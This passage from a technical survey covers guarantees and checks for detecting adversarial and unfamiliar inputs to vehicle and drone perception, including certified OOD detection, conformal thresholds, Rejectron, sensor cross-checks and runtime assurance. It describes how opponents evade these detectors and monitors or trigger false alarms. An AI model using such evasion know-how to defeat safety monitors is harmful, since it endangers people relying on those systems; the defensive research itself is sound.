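The opponent must also stay within the radius. A change of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, which is a third of the budget in most of the attacks described earlier and far smaller than the change paint can cause. Both methods also assume that the opponent starts from an unfamiliar image. They don't limit how far a perturbation can lower the score of a familiar image, so they don't protect against induced alarms. Meinke and colleagues left out familiar images because hardening a classifier on them usually reduces its accuracy.

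Each certificate applies to one unaltered image. The proof for the chimpanzee photograph does not cover a photograph of another chimpanzee, or of the same one from a different angle. When a vehicle meets a new object, it receives the image after any alteration and has no clean copy to certify.

Test-set averages help only if new objects come from the same source as the test set. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives the relevant calculation, although for language models and random perturbations. If 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn images have certificates, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies with 95% confidence that at least about 86% of further images from that source would also have certificates. An opponent can use a different source, or look for an object among the remaining 14%.

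### Conformal detection and the false alarm rate

Conformal detection turns any familiarity score into a detector with a proven limit on false alarms. Engineers set aside n familiar images for calibration and compute their scores. For a new input x, they then calculate a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score S(x) or lower) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p(x) ≤ α. A low p-value means that hardly any calibration image looked as unfamiliar as the new input.

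The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the n calibration images and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new image is then as likely to have the lowest score as the second lowest, and so on through all n + 1 positions. With n = 99 and α = 5%, an alarm requires at most four calibration images to score as low as the new one. The new image must therefore be among the five lowest of 100, which has a probability of 5%, or less if scores tie. In general,

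Pr[p(x) ≤ α] ≤ α for a familiar x

The 5% false alarm rate holds for any network and any distribution of familiar images, but only as an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, a particular system's rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 9,999, it differs by about 0.2 points. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and the familiar images seen in use are exchangeable, which is false if the engineers calibrate on dry roads and the vehicle drives in rain.

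The proof does not involve Q, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so the guarantee does not limit how many of them the detector misses. Even a random score satisfies the guarantee, although it flags only about 5% of unfamiliar inputs. With a better scoring function, an opponent can still evade detection by raising an image's score just above the fifth-lowest calibration score.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stress test to show how far a detector's false alarm rate and miss rate can diverge. The detector, WARDEN, keeps updating itself as it runs and has a certified false alarm rate. The opponent knew WARDEN's code, features and reserve of familiar examples, and moved the features of each unfamiliar input part of the way towards the nearest reserve example.

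| Distance moved | False alarm rate, % | Detection rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.8 | 61.5 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The false alarm certificate held throughout, but the detection rate fell almost to zero. The opponent changed the features directly and did not have to produce images with those features, which makes the attack easier than a real one. The opponent also could not alter the familiar inputs or the reserve.

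Altering familiar inputs breaks exchangeability, so the bound on false alarms no longer holds. A certificate can restore the bound for small changes. Suppose the opponent changes a familiar image x by at most ε per pixel value to produce z. The system computes the highest score that any image within ε of z could have, for instance with IBP, and uses that score in the p-value. Since x is one of those images, this score is at least S(x), so the altered image triggers an alarm only if x would have, and the bound α holds again. But the system also raises the scores of unfamiliar images this way, so it misses more of them.

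### Refusing to answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allowed the opponent to submit any inputs at all, not just small perturbations. In return, the system may refuse to classify some of them. The theory covers classifiers that choose between two labels. The system first learns a classifier h from n labelled familiar examples. The opponent, who knows h and the whole method, then supplies a batch of n test inputs, which may mix ordinary inputs with altered or invented ones. An algorithm called Rejectron decides which inputs to refuse:

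1. Search for another classifier c of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
2. If c disagrees with h on more than a share e of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, and search again among the rest.
3. If no such c exists, stop and let h label the remaining inputs.

The proof assumes that one correct labelling rule f, of the same type as h, applies to both the training examples and the test inputs. Then f is one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong on more than a share e of the test inputs still under consideration, f would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Errors therefore make up at most a share e of the batch. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it seldom refuses unaltered inputs from the same distribution.

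With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors and the share of unaltered inputs that Rejectron refuses are both at most

e = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, e is about 5.9%. If d were a million, which is plausible for a deep network, keeping e at that level would require about 20 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some types of classifier, no other method can do fundamentally better.

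An error limit for the whole batch is weak protection against a rare attack. In a batch of 100,000 inputs, a limit of 5.9% allows about 5,900 errors, so an opponent who contributes only 1,000 inputs could have every one misread without violating the guarantee. Collecting the batch also takes almost three hours at ten frames a second. The method could support a daily review of recordings, but it is too slow for a vehicle's braking decisions.

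A test on handwritten letters shows the benefit of examining images as a batch. For each of eight letters, a simulated opponent found one image that the classifier misread and submitted 3,000 near-copies, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, which judges every image separately, had an error rate of 76.8% on this test set. A simple version of Rejectron that compared the whole test set with the training set detected the cluster of near-copies and had low rates of both error and false rejection. An opponent who used 3,000 different misread images would leave no such cluster, although the theoretical limit on the share of errors would still apply.

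A perfect decoy breaks the assumption of a fixed correct label, because it produces the same image as a real tank but should be labelled "not a tank". No function of the image can label both correctly. The training data contain real tanks, and Rejectron never refuses its training examples, so it accepts a decoy whose image matches one of them. Engineers could satisfy the assumption by defining the correct label as "looks like a tank", but the guarantee would then not cover whether the tank is real.

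Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule gets up to a share η of both familiar and test inputs wrong, no method can always keep both its error rate and its false rejection rate below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% for η = 1%.

### Answering one input at a time

Later work removes the need for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which an opponent inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The system answers or abstains on each input as it arrives. Every wrong answer counts against it, but abstaining counts against it only when the input is ordinary.

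If the system knows the distribution P of ordinary inputs, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that over T inputs it can limit its mistakes to

d × log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

while abstaining on no more than two ordinary inputs on average. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that allows at most 480 mistakes, however many inputs the opponent inserts.

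In practice, P is unknown. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), Blanchard and colleagues establish the best possible trade-off between mistakes and false abstentions for this harder case, assuming the opponent chooses all inputs in advance. A system that balances the two makes on the order of √(dT) of each, or roughly 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constant factors. Making fewer mistakes requires abstaining more often.

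Against an opponent who reacts to the system's answers, the bounds for an unknown P cover only certain types of classifier. For a linear classifier with p input values, the bound includes a p⁵ term. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so p⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷, which makes the bound too large to be useful for any realistic stream.

All these results assume that the system receives the correct label after every input, or at least after every input it answers. This suits one of the motivating examples, a processor that predicts the result of a calculation and can soon check it, but a drone that ignores a disguised lorry may never receive the correct label. The labels must also follow one fixed rule, so a perfect decoy breaks this guarantee as well. Even a small number of permitted mistakes may be too many if one of them can cause a collision.

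### Testing a whole batch for distribution shift

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed a coarser approach, in which the system accepts or refuses an entire batch of test inputs. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the distribution that produced the batch. If that distribution is the same as in training, the system must accept with high probability. One method compares the averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the test inputs with those of the training distribution. If they all match closely, certain classifiers that work on the training data provably work on the test data too.

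Known efficient methods cover fairly simple classifiers, such as those with a flat decision boundary, and training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a bell-shaped one. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the approach to some neural networks. But *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that efficient methods need assumptions about the training distribution even for flat boundaries. Any such assumption is hard to justify for road images.

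Decoys weaken the guarantee by raising λ, a term in the error bound. λ is the lowest total of training error and test error that any single classifier of the permitted type can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error much smaller than λ. Suppose real tanks make up 20% of training inputs and perfect decoys make up 10% of test inputs. A classifier that calls such images tanks is wrong on 10% of the test inputs, and one that doesn't is wrong on 20% of the training inputs. So λ is at least 10%, and the guarantee can hold even if every decoy succeeds. An opponent who wants to trigger the fallback has an easier task, since enough unusual inputs will make the system refuse the whole batch.

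### Smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too deep for IBP. It applies to detectors that flag an image if more than half of its noisy copies score below τ, as the median step of ROSS does. The noise must be Gaussian, with standard deviation σ.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy scores below τ. If the opponent moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r. For small r, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so p cannot change much. In the worst case it falls to

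Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable is below t. The alarm therefore survives every change with r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values. With the noise level recommended for ROSS, σ = 0.1, and p = 99%, the certified distance is about 0.23. If an opponent changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0042 per value, or about 1/255. Increasing σ to 0.25 raises this limit to 2.7/255, but at that noise level ROSS was only slightly better than chance even without an attack.

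The limit per pixel also shrinks as the image grows. At 384 by 384 pixels and σ = 0.1, it is less than 0.1/255. Larger images often tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so the real loss may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

The system also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all 25 copies in ROSS score below τ, the system can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 89%, which halves the certified distance to 0.12. If it used 1,000 copies and all of them scored below τ, the distance would be 0.27, but each frame would need 40 times as much computation.

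Smoothing's one advantage over GOOD and ProoD is that the same proof works in both directions. If 99% of the noisy copies of a familiar image score above τ, no change shorter than 0.23 can trigger an alarm. However, Meinke and colleagues note that an earlier use of smoothing for OOD detection performed much worse than the best ordinary detectors, even without an attack.

### Refusing attacked images, including patches

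A related type of certificate covers familiar images that an opponent has altered to fool the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a method that provably rejects every such image within Euclidean distance ε of the original. Certificates of this type typically use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the network's outputs can change as the image changes. Suppose the difference between any two logits can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the highest logit of the received image exceeds all others by more than Lε, every image within ε of it has the same label, including the original. Otherwise the system rejects the image.

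This check needs only the received image, so it also works for new scenes, but it raises false alarms on clean images whose highest logits are close together. It can also pass a mistake that the network would have made on the unaltered image. The paper contrasts its guarantee with an earlier one by Shumailov and colleagues, under which every flagged image is certain to be an attack but some attacks get through.

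Patches need a different argument, because they make large changes to a small area. The same paper credits CrossCert, published in 2024, with a one-sided detection certificate for patches based on cross-checking predictions. A simple version of such an argument uses masks. Suppose the patch is at most 32 by 32 pixels and the image is 224 by 224. The system makes 36 copies of the image, each with a different 64 by 64 square blacked out, and accepts a label only if the network gives it to all 36. The squares are spaced so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. That copy is identical to the original image with the same square blacked out, so if the network labels it correctly, any label the system accepts is correct.

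The masking guarantee assumes that the opponent uses a single patch no larger than the limit, and that the network recognises the object even with part of it blacked out. Engineers can check the second condition on test images but not on a new scene. The umbrellas that misdirected drones violate the first condition in practice, since a mask large enough to cover the umbrella would also hide most of the person. The argument applies to classifiers, which always give a label, but not to a patch that stops an object detector from drawing a box.

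### What each guarantee covers

The table matches the guarantees to the four attack routes: disguising an unfamiliar object, making the system misread a familiar one, deploying a decoy, and inducing a false alarm. No guarantee covers a perfect decoy. Methods that can abstain can cover imperfect decoys if the image contains enough information to determine the correct label.

| Guarantee | Opponent assumed | Routes covered |
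|---|---|---|
| GOOD and ProoD | Changes each pixel value by no more than the radius, starting from an unfamiliar image that already has a certificate | Disguise |
| Conformal threshold | None; new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration images | None; it bounds false alarms on unaltered familiar inputs |
| Rejectron | Submits any inputs, but commits to the whole batch before the system decides what to refuse; each image has one correct label | Disguise, misreading and imperfect decoys, up to a permitted share of errors |
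| Sequential abstention | Inserts any inputs, but the system learns the correct labels afterwards; if P is unknown, the opponent usually has to choose the inputs in advance | Disguise, misreading and imperfect decoys, up to a permitted number of errors |
| Testable learning | Chooses any test distribution, but the training distribution has a convenient form | Disguise, misreading and imperfect decoys, up to a permitted error rate; the opponent can force a refusal |
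| Randomised smoothing of the score | Moves the image by less than the certified distance | Disguise and induced alarms |
| Lipschitz-margin detection | Moves a familiar image by no more than the budget | Misreading |
| Patch masking | Adds one patch of limited size to a familiar image | Misreading |

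## What do checks other than input novelty add?

An input that looks familiar can still contradict something else the system can measure. For example, a painted outline of an aircraft has no height, and a car that the network has labelled a pedestrian still moves like a car. Engineers can add checks for such contradictions, so that an opponent has to satisfy several constraints at once, which makes deception harder and sometimes physically impossible.

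Some of these checks test a claim about the world. If the perception system reports a lorry with its engine running, a thermal camera can test whether anything at that position is hot. This check needs no model of what familiar images look like, so it can expose errors even when the image is familiar. Other checks use additional signals but still test whether those signals look unusual. For example, *AD$^2$* (2026) describes a network trained to recognise irregularities between overlapping cameras and between consecutive frames. The network's output is a learned score, so an attacker can search for inputs that score well, as with an OOD detector.

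### What a second check is worth

Suppose that each of two checks misses 10% of attacks, and that the system raises an alarm if either check does. An attack then succeeds only if both miss it:

Pr[both miss] = Pr[A misses] × Pr[B misses, given that A misses]

If the misses are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that A misses, so the pair misses only 1% of all attacks. If every attack that defeats A also defeats B, the pair misses 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, a correlation of ρ between the misses gives a joint miss rate of 1% + 9% × ρ. A fairly weak correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the rate, from 1% to 2.8%.

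Even the 10% upper limit applies only to the attacks tested. An opponent who designs an attack to evade both checks may also raise each check's individual miss rate.

Tests on natural failures don't measure the second factor under attack. Darkness blinds a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, so the two sensors may appear to fail independently over thousands of hours of driving. But an attacker looks for the rare design that defeats both. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that an attacker who knows how two measurements are related can often get past a comparison between them.

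A second check also raises the false alarm rate. Two checks that each flag 1% of familiar inputs together flag up to 2%, and an opponent who wants to trigger the fallback has to set off only one check.

### Agreement between sensors

Lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses. Stickers and paint that fool a camera hardly change an object's shape, so they have little effect on those measurements. Many self-driving systems combine lidar with cameras, on the assumption that an attacker cannot fool both at once.

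Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors. They started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. With full access to the camera and lidar networks, they searched for small dents and bulges that would make both networks miss the object. These changes moved points on the surface by about 3.4 centimetres on average.

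The researchers rendered the objects into 100 recorded road scenes, chosen because the system always detected the normal object there. Both networks missed the altered object in 91% to 100% of the scenes, depending on the object and the networks. Random dents of a similar size worked only 8% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Baidu's Apollo software never hit the normal cone in 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. Tests with normal cones would therefore not have revealed the joint failure.

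The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real vehicle detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and a printed, altered one in 1 of 108, but this test did not include the camera. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, with a cone at about one-seventh scale. The system detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, while both networks missed the altered cone at 18. The attack also assumes that the opponent knows the networks, for instance by buying or renting a vehicle and reverse-engineering its software.

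The altered cone was still solid and still reflected laser pulses, but it went undetected because neither network recognised it as an obstacle. A simpler rule could make the vehicle brake for any cluster of laser returns above the road surface, whatever its shape. Because that rule tests whether the lane is empty, reshaping an object by a few centimetres would hardly help an opponent evade it. But the vehicle might then also brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag.

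Pairing a camera with an infrared sensor has a similar weakness. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes a test on aerial images of vehicles with added random noise. Mean average precision, averaged over several levels of strictness, was 20.3% for the ordinary camera, 27.5% for infrared and 28.4% for the two combined, so most of the improvement came from infrared alone. The combination kept unmatched boxes from both sensors, which lowered precision (the share of boxes that were correct) from 66.5% for infrared alone to 51.8%. A patch designed to disrupt both sensors suppressed detection in each sensor and in the combination, although it affected infrared less.

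When sensors give conflicting readings, the system also has to decide which one to rely on. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies roadside mirrors that make a lidar report an obstacle where there is none. A thermal camera can expose such a phantom because it finds no temperature difference from the ground at that position. But a real concrete block may also be as cool as the road. The paper describes a similar problem with ordinary cameras, which in poor light may miss a real obstacle that the lidar has found. A rule that requires both sensors to detect an obstacle would then discard it as a phantom. Driving more cautiously whenever the readings conflict would be safer, but anyone could then use a mirror to slow the vehicle down.

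### Two networks, one camera

Some vehicles have no second type of sensor to compare with the camera. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out, for example, that Tesla's driver-assistance systems deliberately omit lidar and radar. Such a vehicle can still compare the outputs of two networks that analyse the same image.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the boxes an object detector draws around objects with the pixel-by-pixel outlines from a segmentation network. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently. Suppose the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and six of them match. The matched shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the consistency score is their harmonic mean, 0.67. The system raises an alarm if the score falls too low.

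One study attacked 1,000 driving images with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, targeting one network at a time. Comparing the outputs of two networks separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 99.9% for the best pairs and above 85% for every pair. Surprisingly, the networks in the best pairs had similar designs. The attack transferred easily between them but caused different errors in each, so their outputs disagreed.

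The average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images and 0.10 or lower when an attack targeted one network. An adaptive attack targeted both networks and rewarded agreement between them, so that they would be wrong in the same way. It lowered the score only to 0.52, while both networks' mean average precision was below 3%. The check's AUROC against this adaptive attack was 95%.

That 95% is probably an upper limit, because the attack optimised the similarity between the networks' preliminary boxes rather than the consistency score. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit acknowledge that its objective could be improved. Pikoulis and colleagues describe a similar check and call adaptive opponents the most critical subject for future work. Whatever the true figure, a decoy that looks like a lorry should pass the check, because both networks should find a lorry in the same place.

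### Motion and physical laws

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues describe PercepGuard, one of the monitors tested against the umbrella attack on drones. Its network receives only the sequence of boxes around an object and predicts the object's class from their shape, position and movement. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the object detector's label. It raised false alarms on about 5% of ordinary sequences.

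In the main test, patches on cars made an object detector label them as people, which could cause a following vehicle to brake hard on a motorway. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of these attacks when the attacker did not account for it. When the attacker also tried to give the car a pedestrian's bounding box, the largest patches reduced detection to 85.7%. A simulated projector that could alter more than half of the image reduced it to 42.4%.

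Man and colleagues then added the vehicle's own speed and the object's speed relative to it, neither of which comes from the camera. An object with a pedestrian-shaped box is much less likely to be a pedestrian if it is moving as fast as motorway traffic. In simulated driving, they let the attacker control different combinations of sensors.

| Sensors the opponent controls | Attacks detected (%) |
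|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4 |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9 |
| Camera and vehicle speed sensor | 85.3 |
| All three | 72.7 |

PercepGuard missed 0.65% of attacks on the camera alone and 27% of attacks coordinated across all three sensors. The extra measurements help only while the opponent cannot falsify them consistently. The lidar contributed less than the speed sensor, probably because a bounding box's change in size already reveals relative speed. Attacking the speed sensor requires a device within a few centimetres of the vehicle, which is very hard to arrange from the roadside.

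The 72.7% is also lower than the 85.7% that PercepGuard achieved without speed measurements, although the images were different. Man and colleagues suggest that a model with more inputs gives the opponent more to manipulate.

PercepGuard tests only whether an object's movement fits its label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports an attack that slightly shifts an object's bounding boxes so that the vehicle predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The boxes still moved much as a car's would, so the attacker had little reason to disguise their movement further.

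Checking that motion is smooth is also a weak test. Xie and colleagues also tested their umbrella against VisionGuard, which predicts a drone's own motion and looks for deviations. In simulation, VisionGuard missed the attack at every threshold they tried, including those at which normal tracking triggered an alarm. The false box changed gradually, so the drone's approach looked like an ordinary manoeuvre. Measuring range directly would be a better test because it would show the distance shrinking.

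Engineers can also write physical rules by hand. *PerceMon* (2021) gives the example of requiring an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. Such rules are easy to inspect, but object detectors often lose an object for a frame or two even without interference, so a strict rule may cause many false alarms.

Rules based on how a sensor works can be harder for an attacker to satisfy. A roadside mirror deflects a lidar's pulse to another object and back. The lidar calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places a phantom of that object behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tests whether the suspected phantom is darker than the background at the same range. In recordings, phantoms returned 14% to 17% as much light as the background.

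An opponent who knows how the software works still has to make a real reflection brighter to defeat this test. One way to try is to look for a brighter object to reflect. A parked white car did not help, as its phantom reached only 13.5%. When the researchers doubled the phantoms' brightness in software, the test still confirmed the phantom in all 18 simulated drives, as early as before. The defence recognised 81.6% of phantoms in simulation and 89.3% on real recordings. An opponent might do better with a reflective road sign, which returns far more light than a car body.

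### Sending a signal and checking the reply

A radar, lidar or ultrasonic sensor emits a signal and measures the echo. If every pulse is the same, an opponent can record one and transmit false echoes. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) proposes changing the signal at random so that an opponent cannot predict it, then checking whether the echo matches the signal sent.

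In the simplest version, the sensor occasionally skips a pulse. A strong echo during that silence must come from another transmitter. Suppose the sensor skips each pulse with 10% probability, and an opponent sends a false echo for every scheduled pulse without checking whether it was sent. Over 50 scheduled pulses, the probability that the opponent never transmits during a silence is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

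An opponent can try to detect each change and respond to it, but the speed of light limits how near a false obstacle can appear. Suppose a device 30 metres ahead needs 100 nanoseconds to detect a coded laser pulse and send a reply. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and the lidar halves the round trip to calculate distance, so the delay adds 15 metres. The false obstacle therefore appears at least 45 metres away. Even a faster device could not make the obstacle appear nearer than the device. If the pulses were predictable, the opponent could transmit early and choose almost any distance.

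*Who is in Control?* (2020) applies the same idea to vehicle radar by randomising the waveform, and also checks for small hardware differences that distinguish transmitters. For ultrasonic sensors, *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes coded pings and groups of receivers that can help locate the source of a false echo. The experimental evidence for the original method is less direct because it comes from magnetic rotation sensors and radio-tag readers.

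Reflection is the clearest way to defeat a coded signal. A mirror or the radar lens on a Gerbera decoy returns the latest pulse with the correct code. The code proves that the echo came from the sensor's own signal, but not what reflected it or whether it took a straight path. Coded pulses therefore block false transmitters, but detecting passive deception requires other checks, such as the brightness test in MirrorGuard.

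A camera emits no signal, but the vehicle carrying it can move to change its viewpoint. If a drone 100 metres above an airfield moves 20 metres sideways, the top of a real aircraft's 5-metre-high tail shifts by about 1 metre relative to the ground behind it. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 70-degree lens, that is about 14 pixels, which software can measure. A painted outline shows no such shift. To pass this check, the opponent has to build a decoy of the right height, such as a good inflatable. Moving also takes time, which a vehicle about to brake may not have.

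### Secrets, chance and captured equipment

Developers can also make the detector harder to predict. One approach follows cryptography, where the method is public and only a key is secret. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) applies this principle to detecting attacked images. In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019), the key selects which of a network's features the detector uses. An attacker who doesn't know which features were selected has to disturb all of them or guess.

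The number of possible keys can be a misleading measure of security. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes a classifier that shuffles the pixels within each block of an image according to a key. A block of 16 pixels has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible arrangements. But *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. A likely reason is that a perturbation designed for a slightly wrong key may still work, whereas a password has to be exactly right.

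A defence can also use randomness at run time. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) uses defensive patches with randomised patterns to expose an opponent's patch. On 147 sequences attacked so that cars would be mistaken for pedestrians, three versions of the method had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.78 for PercepGuard. (F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that were correct.) The difference is modest given so few sequences. The attacks targeted the object detector, so the comparison gives little indication of how the method would perform against an opponent who expected the random patches.

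Capturing a drone affects stored keys and fresh randomness differently. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) adopts the rule that a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract, but replacing its own key requires retraining the model. The key for the pixel-shuffling defence is meant to stay on a secure server, but a drone that must work without a radio link has to carry it on board. Giving each drone its own key would limit the loss after a capture, although an attack built on the captured drone might still transfer to the others.

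Random selection for each frame still helps somewhat after the opponent has captured the detector, because the opponent has to paint the lorry before the selection is made. Suppose the detector picks one of ten versions of itself for each frame, and the opponent's pattern fools eight of them. The pattern has an 80% chance of passing one frame, but only a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing ten in a row. This helps only if a single alarm is enough to count as a detection. If each version also flags 5% of ordinary frames, independently, ten ordinary frames have about a 40% chance of causing a false alarm.

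With a captured unit, the opponent can test patterns against all ten versions in advance until one fools them all. The random choice of version then makes no difference, just as averaging over random noise can defeat a smoothed score. Checks based on physical constraints hold up better after capture. An opponent who has taken apart a lidar and read all its software still cannot make a device 30 metres away answer an unpredictable pulse early enough to appear 10 metres away.

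## What may a runtime assurance system conclude from an alarm, or from silence?

A runtime assurance system normally leaves the learned component in control unless the OOD detector raises an alarm, in which case the fallback takes over. This makes sense if what the camera sees depends on weather and chance, but an opponent who can influence the detector's score can deliberately trigger or suppress the alarm.

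### What silence is worth

A safety case consists of documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments that a system is acceptably safe. According to Hodge and colleagues, it is the most widely used way to make that argument. For learned perception with a monitor, one link in the chain might be this calculation:

risk per mission = Pr[attack] × Pr[perception is wrong, given an attack] × (1 − β) × Pr[hazard, given an undetected error]

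Suppose an opponent attacks on 10% of missions, half of the attacks mislead perception, and an undetected error causes a hazard 20% of the time. The risk per mission is then 0.01 × (1 − β), where β is the detection rate. If tests with rain, fog and unknown objects gave β = 0.95, the engineers would calculate a risk of 0.0005, or one hazard in 2,000 missions. But if the detector catches only 5% of the opponent's inputs, the true risk is 19 times higher, at 0.0095, or about one hazard in 105 missions.

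The engineers measured β on the wrong inputs, even if they measured it carefully. Further tests on natural novelty would make the estimate of 0.95 more precise but would not reveal the mistake.

An opponent can also change the other factors. Opponents who see that attacks work will probably attack more often, and they can make each error more harmful by waiting for a dangerous moment. If attacks occurred on half of all missions and 80% of undetected errors caused a hazard, the risk with β = 0.05 would be 0.19 per mission.

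The same example shows how much the detector's signal changes the probability that an attack is under way, which is 10% beforehand. The table gives the probability afterwards, assuming a false alarm rate of 5% and an opponent who is trying to evade the detector.

| Detection rate β under attack | Probability of attack after silence | Probability of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
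| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10.5% | 0.02% |

In the middle row, β equals α, so the signal carries no information about the attack. The last row uses the miss rate of the undefended softmax score under a perturbation of 8/255. In this row, silence slightly raises the estimated probability of an attack, because altered images almost never trigger an alarm and ordinary ones sometimes do.

A cautious safety case would therefore assume β = 0 for any attack that no certificate covers. Adaptive tests cannot justify a higher value, since a better attack may always exist. In the example, this assumption raises the risk only from 0.0095 to 0.01. To get back to 0.0005 without relying on the detector, the engineers would have to reduce the probability that an error causes a hazard from 20% to 1%, which they can do only by changing how the vehicle behaves.

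Hodge and colleagues explain that runtime monitoring should check whether design assumptions still hold. One of those assumptions may be that nobody is manipulating the input. A novelty detector cannot confirm this, because a successful evasion looks the same to the detector as normal operation.

### Alarms at a moment the opponent chooses

An alarm shows only that the score fell below τ. The cause may be a new kind of object, dirt on the lens, an ordinary image that happens to score low, or an attacker who wants the fallback to take over.

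Fallbacks are rarely safe at every moment. Suppose an emergency stop is dangerous during 2% of driving time, when a lorry is following too closely. If the detector raises one false alarm per 100 hours at random, a dangerous stop occurs about once in 5,000 hours. An opponent who can time alarms for those moments can make every induced stop dangerous. Testing the fallback at random moments would still give a reassuring 2%, just as testing the detector on natural novelty gave 0.95.

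The opponent can also choose how long the fallback lasts. A fallback such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, becomes less accurate over time. With a heading error of one degree, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres a second and is 6 metres off course after about 70 seconds. Dead reckoning may be adequate during a short camera fault but not when an opponent keeps the alarm active.

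Engineers also have to decide when the learned component may take over again. If it does so as soon as the score recovers, an opponent can make the system switch back and forth. If it stays disconnected until a person has inspected the vehicle, a single induced alarm ends the mission. If operators respond to a run of false alarms by lowering the threshold τ, evasion becomes easier.

### The threshold as a game

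A stricter threshold (a higher τ) makes evasion harder but induced alarms easier. One can describe the choice as a game in which the defender picks the threshold and the opponent picks the attack. Suppose the defender loses 10 units from a successful evasion and 5 from a needless fallback. These values and the success rates below are invented. Each cell gives the defender's expected loss, which the opponent tries to maximise.

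| Threshold | Opponent tries to evade | Opponent tries to induce an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% × 10 = 2 | 80% × 5 = 4 |
| Lenient | 80% × 10 = 8 | 40% × 5 = 2 |

An opponent who knows the threshold picks the worse cell in its row. The defender then loses 4 with the strict threshold and 8 with the lenient one, so the strict one is better. The defender can do slightly better by choosing at random, using the strict threshold 75% of the time. The expected loss is then 3.5 whichever attack the opponent chooses:

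evasion: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5

induced alarm: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5

This works only if the opponent cannot tell which threshold is in use before attacking.

A fixed threshold between the two might do as well as randomising between them. If the success rates change smoothly with τ and the two expected losses are equal at some threshold, that threshold is the best fixed choice. There is no reason to expect it to give the conventional false alarm rate of 5%. The game also leaves out ordinary false alarms, which favour a more lenient setting, and treats the opponent's gain from each outcome as equal to the defender's loss.

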